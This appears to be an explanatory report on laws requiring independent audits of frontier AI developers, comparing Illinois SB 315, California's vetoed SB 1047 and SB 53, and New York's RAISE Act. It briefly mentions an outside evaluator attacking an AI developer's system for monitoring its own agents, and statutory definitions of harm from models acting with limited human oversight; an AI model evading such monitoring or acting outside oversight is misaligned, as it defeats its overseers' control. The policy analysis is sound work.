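# Third-party audit requirements for frontier AI developers and whether they are too strict

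## What a third-party audit of an AI developer checks, and what makes an audit rule strict

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside party checks whether the company meets stated safety requirements and issues a signed report. Accounting firms do something similar when they examine the books of listed companies, and some US lawmakers want to extend the practice to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois was the first state to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 6, 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have laws with closely matching definitions and thresholds, but they don't require an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Whether an audit requirement is too strict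 depends on what the auditor does at the company.

### Models, thresholds and safety frameworks

The laws concern foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. Chatbots and coding agents run on them. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time.

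Legislators identify the most capable models by the computation used to train them, because a company needs to know in advance whether the law covers it. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and the like) over a model's whole training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version that one chamber sends to the other), also counts later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. The Illinois text adds a test of $500 million in annual revenue to identify "large frontier developers", who have heavier duties.

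Computing power is only a proxy for risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define frontier AI by performance, as any AI no more than a year behind the state of the art, because capability bears more directly on risk. That seems right, but a company can calculate the number of training operations before training begins, which it can't do for capability. Bommasani and colleagues accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the cutoff.

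A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had published one as of May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Typically the company names some dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, sets a threshold at which a model counts as having them, and lists the safeguards it will add once a model crosses that threshold. It also describes how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and who has to approve a release. In the Illinois text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain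 kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily. Illinois makes them compulsory for large developers but leaves most of the content to the company.

### Four ways to check a developer

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its own framework, and Homewood and colleagues point out that many insiders, including board members, can't either.

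The simplest remedy is an internal review, in which the company's own staff go through its tests and records. They know where everything is and what the jargon means, but they also work for a company that wants to release its product. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Homewood and colleagues treat internal review as a complement to external audits, because a company that finds and fixes its own problems first will spend less on the external audit.

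An outside model evaluation tests the model rather than the company. The evaluators usually reach the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses), set it difficult or dangerous tasks, and report what it can do and how it behaves. Most third-party scrutiny of frontier AI has taken this form, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

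Even a perfect test of a finished model would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for some of the worst risks, since a company may have used the model internally long before release, and that much of the danger depends on the controls around the model. Apollo evaluates models for a living and wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point holds up. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the underlying mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, an evaluator might find the public chatbot well guarded while the company's engineers use a version with far broader permissions, or the company might connect the same model to a new tool a week after the test.

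In a periodic compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company met a list of requirements over the past year, such as running the tests it promised and restricting access to the model weights. In the lightest versions, the auditor only reads documents and does not examine a model. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance audits from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to contain the risk.

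An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and reviews it continuously, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee in a similar job. US nuclear plants have had similar resident inspectors. The practice is very new at AI companies, and the early cases were short visits. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised evaluators ongoing access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the arrangement but considers it well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

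An embedded evaluator can come across a problem that nobody thought to write a rule about, but this kind of review has no obvious pass mark. Although a compliance audit has one, it mainly finds problems that the rules mention.

### One audit from start to finish

An audit starts with a requirement. Suppose the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, and in that framework the developer has promised to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough to release) accurate after release. The developer hires an auditor. Under the Illinois text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

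No one can directly check a promise to "keep the safety case accurate," so the company, or a firm it pays, breaks the promise down into controls, which are concrete measures that an auditor can confirm are in place. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, two named team members watch over the safety case, the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents, and staff review the threats every quarter and meet after each release. The auditor checks a random sample of the controls.

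The auditor uses organisation charts and board minutes to learn who is supposed to make decisions, and approval emails and incident reports to check whether those people made them. Interviews help fill in what was not written down. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one task from start to finish and notes who does what. System logs and live tests provide the most detailed evidence, but they also expose the most secrets. The Illinois text entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

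Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors in the draft findings and recording its objections, while the auditor keeps control of the conclusions. The lead auditor then signs the report. Illinois requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the methods and any conflicts of interest.

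Before anyone else reads the report, the developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kinds of information it removed and why. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and the redacted version, and sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

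The audit report is evidence, not a judgment, so the regulator then decides whether to ask questions, go to court, or take no action. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The audit provision itself does not take a model off the market.

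### A clean report on a dangerous model

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch.

Suppose a developer called Alder promises in its framework to run a 200-question biology test before each release and add extra safeguards if the model gets more than 60% of the questions right. Its new model gets 48%. Two named officers sign the result, Alder files it, and some months later the auditor finds everything in order. But the questions come from textbooks, and most amateurs fail because their laboratory work keeps going wrong. Alder's model is very good at helping people work through failed experiments, which the test doesn't measure. Alder has therefore released a dangerous model while keeping every promise in its framework.

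Birch promises to review threats every quarter and to have a safety officer sign off on each model before release. It skipped two of the reviews, and the officer signed off on its latest model three days after launch. The auditor has to report these lapses even though the model is poor at biology, worse at hacking, and could hardly hurt anyone.

Both auditors were right, because they were asking whether the company did what it said it would. Birch's bad report is still useful, since a company that skips its checks on a harmless model may well skip them on the next one. Alder is the harder problem because when companies write the promises that auditors hold them to, the safest promises are modest and vague. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause from Anthropic's 2025 framework saying the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and it's hard to see how any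 auditor could find a breach of that.

An adequacy review might have found Alder's test inadequate if the reviewer knew enough about laboratory work. But the verdict would then depend on the reviewer's judgement instead of a written rule, and a company facing a fine could fairly object to that.

### Six questions that decide how strict a rule is

People who call an audit rule strict, or toothless, could be talking about any of six things.

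1. Who is covered? A lower threshold for computing power or revenue brings in more companies. Some costs of a review stay the same however small its scope, as Homewood and colleagues note, so the same duty weighs more on a small developer.

2. What does the auditor measure the company against? It could be the company's own framework, a list of duties in the statute, or an outside technical standard. The most demanding version is an adequacy test, which asks whether the safeguards are good enough. Alder passes an audit against its own framework and could fail an adequacy test.

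3. How often? Yearly reviews are standard in many industries. AI systems change faster than most audited things, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A fixed date also gives staff time to tidy up. A rule can instead tie audits to events, such as a release or a serious incident, or require continuous review.

4. How much does the auditor see? This is more than a matter of how far the doors open. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to play the auditor, and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and the computing power they had. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra data and computing power mattered more than deeper access. For catching a developer that swaps in a response to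 a different input, access was decisive. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much trust a conclusion deserves given the auditor's access and methods.

5. Who picks and pays the auditor? If the developer does both, a ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest problem. Brundage and colleagues worry about what remains, which is that an auditor may expect next year's contract to depend on a friendly report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would also rule out evaluators that have other significant business with AI companies. A stricter rule would take the choice of auditor away from the developer altogether.

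6. What follows a bad report? Possibly nothing, or embarrassment, or a fine. Homewood and colleagues also consider a commitment to hold back certain releases until the company has fixed the fault, which would bite much harder than a fine of a few million dollars on a company with billions in revenue. Apollo makes the same point about embedded evaluators in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026): if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development, the exercise may not amount to much.

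A rule can be strict on one of these points and lenient on another, and the points affect each other. If a rule lets a company write its own framework, heavy penalties give the company more reason to make it vague. Heavy penalties may also reduce what the auditor learns. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees hold back for fear of retaliation or legal trouble, and that a review showing the company knew of a harm and did too little could help establish negligence in court. A legislature that raised the fines without changing the standard could end up with less informative audits.

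## The audit duty in California's vetoed SB 1047

California nearly had an audit law two years before Illinois. Its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 on August 29, 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required auditors to do more than check whether a company kept its own promises. The audit duty takes up about a page in section 22603(e) of the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

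### Which models the bill covered

Until 2027, the bill would have defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power, priced at average cloud rates when training began. The developer could estimate that cost itself, as long as the estimate was reasonable. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power. The bill set no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one very expensive model would have had the same duties as Google.

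Together, the two tests imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations ($100 million for 10^26), or $3.60 an hour for a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. If such a chip rented for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer could use up to 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the audit duty applied. Falling prices would therefore have narrowed the bill's reach without a vote. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the computing thresholds by regulation, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, acknowledged that the legislature might have to step in if 10^26-operation models became cheap and turned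 out to be dangerous.

When the committee met, the bill covered no model on the market. The most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold, and the committee described the models the bill would cover as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", such as copies and versions combined with other software. Read literally, the final definition includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which may have been an accident. Yet the committee had noted OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which costs very little. The developer still had to protect the original model against unsafe modification, so an auditor could have examined the risk from cheap fine-tuning under that requirement.

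### What the auditor had to do

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor every year to independently audit its compliance with section 22603. The auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" and any regulations the state issued.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the work. The bill doesn't define materials. The safety and security protocol (SB 1047's name for a safety framework) clearly counts, and so do test records and internal emails. It's less clear whether an auditor could have insisted on running its own tests on the model. The developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, but those records would have been of limited use to an auditor who couldn't query the model.

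The auditor's report had four required parts:

1. A detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply.
2. Any instances of noncompliance the auditor had identified, and any recommendations for improving the company's policies and processes.
3. A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company had named senior people to be responsible for compliance and given them the power to do the job.
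4. The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer then had to publish a redacted copy "conspicuously" and send the same copy to the state attorney general. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The attorney general could demand the full report, but journalists and competitors could not have obtained it under California's public records law. The developer had to keep the full version for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

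The bill let the developer decide what to redact, and the main check on those redactions was that the attorney general could ask for the original. It also set no deadline for publication.

SB 1047 also did not tie the audit to a model's release. Suppose Alder, the invented company whose biology test missed the real danger, had started training a covered model in February 2026 and released it in September. Before training, Alder would have needed its protocol, its cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The auditor could have arrived in December, after the release. A bad report would not by itself have taken the model off the market, although the attorney general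 could have used it in a lawsuit seeking penalties or a court order.

### Compliance with what?

Much of section 22603 consists of requirements of a kind auditors routinely check, such as whether the company wrote its protocol before it began training, reviewed it within the past year, and reported each safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Birch, the careless company with the harmless model, would have failed such checks if its model had been large enough to be covered.

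The audit also covered the developer's own protocol, because the company had to ensure that staff implemented it "as written". Since a company that writes its own rules can make them too vague to audit, the bill required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. A promise that the company "may" consult outside experts would have been unlikely to meet that standard.

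But the protocol also had to be good enough. It had to set out protections that, if carried out, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill listed these kinds of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
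- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count as critical harm. A separate provision barred the developer from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered the company's internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

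An auditor checking compliance with section 22603 would have had to look beyond Alder's paperwork. The bill required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model poses an unreasonable risk, and a textbook quiz that ignores failed laboratory work arguably doesn't do that. SB 1047 was demanding in that it called for a compliance audit that included an adequacy review, to use Homewood and colleagues' terms.

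Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, but it isn't a checklist. The bill named four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met it: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other companies would have given an auditor concrete evidence, since every covered developer had to publish a redacted protocol, but it would not have revealed a risk that the whole industry had overlooked. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or "mass casualties".

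A timid auditor might have avoided judging whether a model's remaining risk was reasonable. The first part of the report is about the developer's "steps to comply", so the auditor could have described those steps at length and said little about the risk. That seems a poor reading of the bill, because releasing an unreasonably risky model breached section 22603, just as filing a report late did, and the auditor had to report the breaches it identified. But the text allowed that reading, and the state's audit rules would have had to exclude it.

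### The state's power to set audit rules

Another part of the bill, section 11547.6 of the Government Code, would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue "binding auditing requirements" by January 1, 2027, and regulations every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. The agency would have had to consider existing standards, hear from academics, industry, government and the open-source community, and keep its rules consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

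This was a broad power, because the bill left almost every safeguard of an auditor's honesty and competence to the regulations. The bill required the audit to be independent, but it didn't specify whether an auditor could own shares in the developer, sell it other services, or accept a fee that depended on the result. It also set no qualifications for auditors, and each developer would choose its own. The audits could have been strict or close to meaningless, depending on how actively the agency used its power.

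A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the audit rules before they took effect. The governor would appoint five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would appoint the other four, two of them academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. It is strange that the bill reserved no seat for someone with auditing experience, given that the board had the final say on the audit rules.

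SB 1047 would have let the agency set binding rules for how auditors conduct audits, but on preventing critical harm the agency could only have issued guidance that developers had to "consider". An auditor might therefore have had detailed rules on sampling and conflicts of interest but no binding standard for the most important question, whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

The timetable was also awkward, because audits would have started in January 2026 but the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules. Unless it issued them early, the first auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, in a field where hardly anyone had done such an audit.

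The drafting also has two cross-reference errors of the kind that creep in when people renumber a bill late. The clause requires auditors to follow regulations under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6, which is about computing thresholds, but the audit rules are in subdivision (e). The provision on penalties for auditors cites the paragraph on publishing the report instead of the next one, which bans misrepresentation. A court could probably have worked out what the legislature meant.

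### How the clause changed during 2024

The bill did not require audits at first. Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes the spring version, in which a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' own annual certification reports and set up an "optional" scheme for accrediting auditors. A developer could get a "limited duty exemption" from most of the requirements by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities, which it had to determine before training the model.

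At its hearing on June 18, the Assembly privacy committee abolished the exemption, giving every developer of a covered model the same duties, and made audits mandatory from January 1, 2028. This first version of the mandate was by far the strictest, because a developer had to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model.

The committee said in the same analysis that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". But if a company can't release a product without a certificate, and only state-approved examiners can issue one, the state is running something close to a licensing system with private examiners. The committee also called the bill's requirements "not onerous", because they applied only to models costing over $100 million, resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and required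 shutdown only for models under the developer's control. None of those reasons is specifically about audits. In its paragraph explaining the audit amendment, the committee didn't discuss what audits would cost or whether enough auditors existed.

The certificate stayed in the bill for about two weeks. The California Legislature's version of July 3, a day after the bill cleared the Assembly Judiciary Committee, replaced it with a yearly audit, and release no longer depended on the result. That version also dropped accreditation and left the Division only to issue guidance on good auditing. The developer would have had to attach its latest audit report to a yearly certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. An officer who knowingly signed a false certification could have been prosecuted.

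The last big changes came in August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains them from a supporter's point of view, since Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They also replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a signed "statement of compliance" to the attorney general. Calvin notes that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied. The officer signing the statement still had to assess the harms the model might cause, consider whether the protocol might be insufficient to prevent them, and explain how the officer had verified compliance.

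Other August changes made the audit itself tougher. The state's guidance for auditors became binding regulation, auditors faced civil penalties for knowing misrepresentations, and developers had to publish the redacted reports. The start date also moved up by two years, from 2028 to 2026. Calvin's overview doesn't mention the new date. It probably arrived with the amendments of August 19, because it was in the California Legislature's text of August 22, and the amendments of that day appear to have concerned only the makeup of the board, according to LexBlog. The earlier date created the awkward timetable, since under the July version the Division would have had several years to write its guidance before the first audit.

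| | June 20 version | July 3 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2026 |
| What the developer needs | A certificate before using or releasing a model | A yearly audit | A yearly audit |
| State control of auditors | Accreditation | Guidance only | Binding rules, due by January 2027 |
| Who receives the result | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the attorney general, with redactions; the attorney general can demand the full report |

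The August amendments also changed what the auditor would measure. In July, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model, and it had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough to show this. The final version replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and let developers choose the specific tests later, as long as they recorded them before release. Calvin explains that models behave unexpectedly and testing is iterative, which is fair. Reasonable care is also easier to audit, because it concerns what the company did rather than how a future model will turn out. But auditors lost something useful, since the July text would have required Alder to commit to a pass mark before it knew how its model would score.

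Lawmakers weakened the audit duty in some ways and strengthened it in others. Within weeks they dropped its strictest feature, the certificate before release, and they later removed the threat of perjury. They also made the audits start earlier, opened the reports to the public and restored binding state rules for auditors. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

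### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) describes the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating the Board of Frontier Models, but never mentions audits.

Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The committee had conceded part of this in June, when it wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm. Starting in 2027, the state could have lowered the computing threshold to cover such models, but the $100 million cost test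 would still have excluded cheaper ones, so the objection has some force.

He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a general-purpose model that drafts emails for one customer may help another with a cyberattack, and the developer can't tell these uses apart by looking at where it sells the product.

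Newsom's remaining complaint was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wrote that any California-only approach had to be based on evidence and science. He did not make this complaint about the audit clause specifically, though one could, given how little the committee had offered in support of it.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

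Newsom did not list the audits among his reasons for the veto. He may still have objected to them, since a veto message is a short political document and "stringent standards" could include the audit duty. But the veto is weak evidence that the audits were too strict. He objected that the bill's thresholds covered too few models, and extending the bill to smaller models would have put more companies under audit.

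After the veto, Newsom convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop a framework for regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group's work became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener later wrote a new bill, SB 53.

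## The audit duty after SB 1047: California, New York and Illinois

Bills in California and New York included audit clauses in 2025, soon after the veto, but lawmakers in both states removed them before the bills became law. Illinois kept its clause, which began as a near copy of SB 1047's. Many of the differences between the two clauses date from eight days in May 2026.

### California's audit clause for 2030

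Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 0 with no audit duty. It would have required large developers to publish a safety framework but set no standard for its contents. The Assembly privacy committee, which had made audits mandatory in SB 1047 the year before, then added them to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, contains the full clause.

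From January 1, 2030, a developer with a frontier model and more than $100 million in annual revenue would have had to retain an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework over the past year, and listed any passages too unclear to determine compliance. The list was a good idea because an auditor would have had to flag a promise that the company "may" consult outside experts, giving the company a reason to write something firmer next time. But the clause did not require anyone to check whether the framework was any good, so Alder, the invented company whose biology test missed the real danger, would have passed.

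The auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor (rather than the developer) would have sent the attorney general a "high-level summary". An auditor who knowingly misrepresented or left out a material fact would have risked a fine of up to $10,000. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. The public would have seen very little, because the summaries were exempt from the public records law and the attorney general's annual report could only give anonymized, aggregated information about them. With only a handful of companies covered, that report probably couldn't have included much detail without identifying them.

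The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It acknowledged that people commenting on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues had called the market for outside evaluators immature, but replied that governments can and should help such markets grow, and that a 2030 start gave auditors a "four-year runway". This was a better argument than the committee made in 2024, when it explained its audit amendment without discussing whether enough auditors existed. However, the 2030 date lasted only about seven weeks, and a distant deadline can create an industry only if people believe it will hold.

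Some of the committee's other reasons don't fit the clause. It quoted the California report, which praised third-party evaluation partly because thousands of people are willing to take part and they don't have contracts with AI developers. Those advantages apply to outside researchers who probe a model, but not to a single firm that the developer hires to check its compliance.

By September, lawmakers had removed the audit clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists this first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce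 and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee did not record which opponents objected to the audits, or whether they were worried about cost, secrecy or the supply of auditors. The deletion therefore shows that lawmakers were willing to give up the clause in a negotiation, but it is poor evidence that audits starting in 2030 would have been unworkable.

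SB 53 became law without an audit requirement. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and with each new frontier model it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply with the disclosure rule by saying so.

### New York's RAISE Act and the verification bills

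In its July analysis, the California committee called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It correctly wrote that the New York bill had passed both houses, but wrongly wrote that the bill required independent audits, since that requirement had already been removed.

California's committee defended its own audit clause partly by pointing to a New York mandate that no longer existed. The committee's footnote links to amendment A of the New York Assembly bill, but the governor signed print B, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, the bill as introduced, includes a safety protocol "or audit report" in its definition of "appropriate redactions". The later text reproduced in the Emerging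 Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* mentions only the protocol in that definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, describes an annual review that the developer conducts itself.

According to Hunton, the version that passed still required developers to have safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and show the attorney general the unredacted protocol on request. This was close to SB 1047's standard, but the bill did not require an auditor to check whether developers met it.

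Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the legislature replaced its text in 2026 with one much closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the amending bill, A 9449, with the California law. The RAISE Act now requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. The act has no audit duty, which is why Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as going a significant step further than California and New York.

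Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, is trying to restore an audit requirement. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced on May 15, would add a yearly check by a "third party verifier". The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on July 29 with the same text. Each chamber sent its bill to a committee.

The verifier would report on four matters:

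- whether the developer complied with its framework;
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail;
- whether the developer's redactions to its published documents were lawful;
- whether what the developer told the public or officials about catastrophic risk conflicts with the verifier's findings.

The last two are useful additions. A company that redacts its own documents is tempted to hide more than the law allows, and an outsider who has read the unredacted versions is well placed to notice. Comparing public statements with the findings could also catch a company that claims more in its press releases than its framework supports.

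The developer could choose its verifier until the end of 2028, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could hire only verifiers accredited by the state office that oversees the RAISE Act. The office would have to write the accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, and review them every year. The rules would cover expertise, conflicts of interest, the grounds for losing accreditation, how much access verifiers get and the minimum contents of their reports. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking a job at a frontier developer for some time afterwards. The ban on financial stakes applies only before 2029, so after that the accreditation rules would have to prevent them. The ban on fees that depend on the result has no end date.

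Under the New York bills, the verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of completing the report. The public would not get the full report, but the state office and the attorney general could inspect an unredacted copy on request.

The bills would take effect 30 days after becoming law, or 30 days after the RAISE Act takes effect if that is later, without the long delay found in California and Illinois. Developers would therefore need verifiers before the state had any rules for verifiers, much as audits under SB 1047 would have started a year before its audit rules were due. New York's drafters limited the problem by writing basic independence rules into the bill.

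### How SB 1047's clause returned in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as technical changes to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. It then saw no action for about a year. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text with an AI safety law.

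Most of the amendment followed SB 53, but the audit clause came from SB 1047. The audit report had the same four parts as in SB 1047, and the rules on the auditor's methods and access used nearly the same words. Audits would start in January 2027. The clause had no rule on financial interests and no deadline for publication. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency could see the report on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

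Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which moved the clause's start date to January 2028 and added the rules on competence, financial interests and fees. It also introduced the test of substantial compliance and the 30-day deadline for publication. Developers gained the right to impose security conditions on the auditor and to keep their own redactions in the version that officials see. Some changes made the audit stricter and others looser, so the amendment looks like a compromise, although its text contains no explanation.

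The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, two days after the new audit clause appeared, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Both Republicans and Democrats sponsored it. SB 1047 had spent nearly seven months in the California legislature, where the fight over it changed the audit clause several times. Illinois settled its clause in just over two weeks, which left little time to test the wording.

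### What section 10(d) requires

The Illinois House passed the Senate's text unamended, and sections 10 to 25 of the enacted version, Public Act 104-0538, match the engrossed text. The audit procedure in section 10(d) is therefore now law. Its wording allows more leeway than it first appears to.

Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The state's requirement to have a framework begins the same day, so an auditor who arrived that January would have almost nothing to examine. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could sign the contract in December 2028 and publish the report well into 2029.

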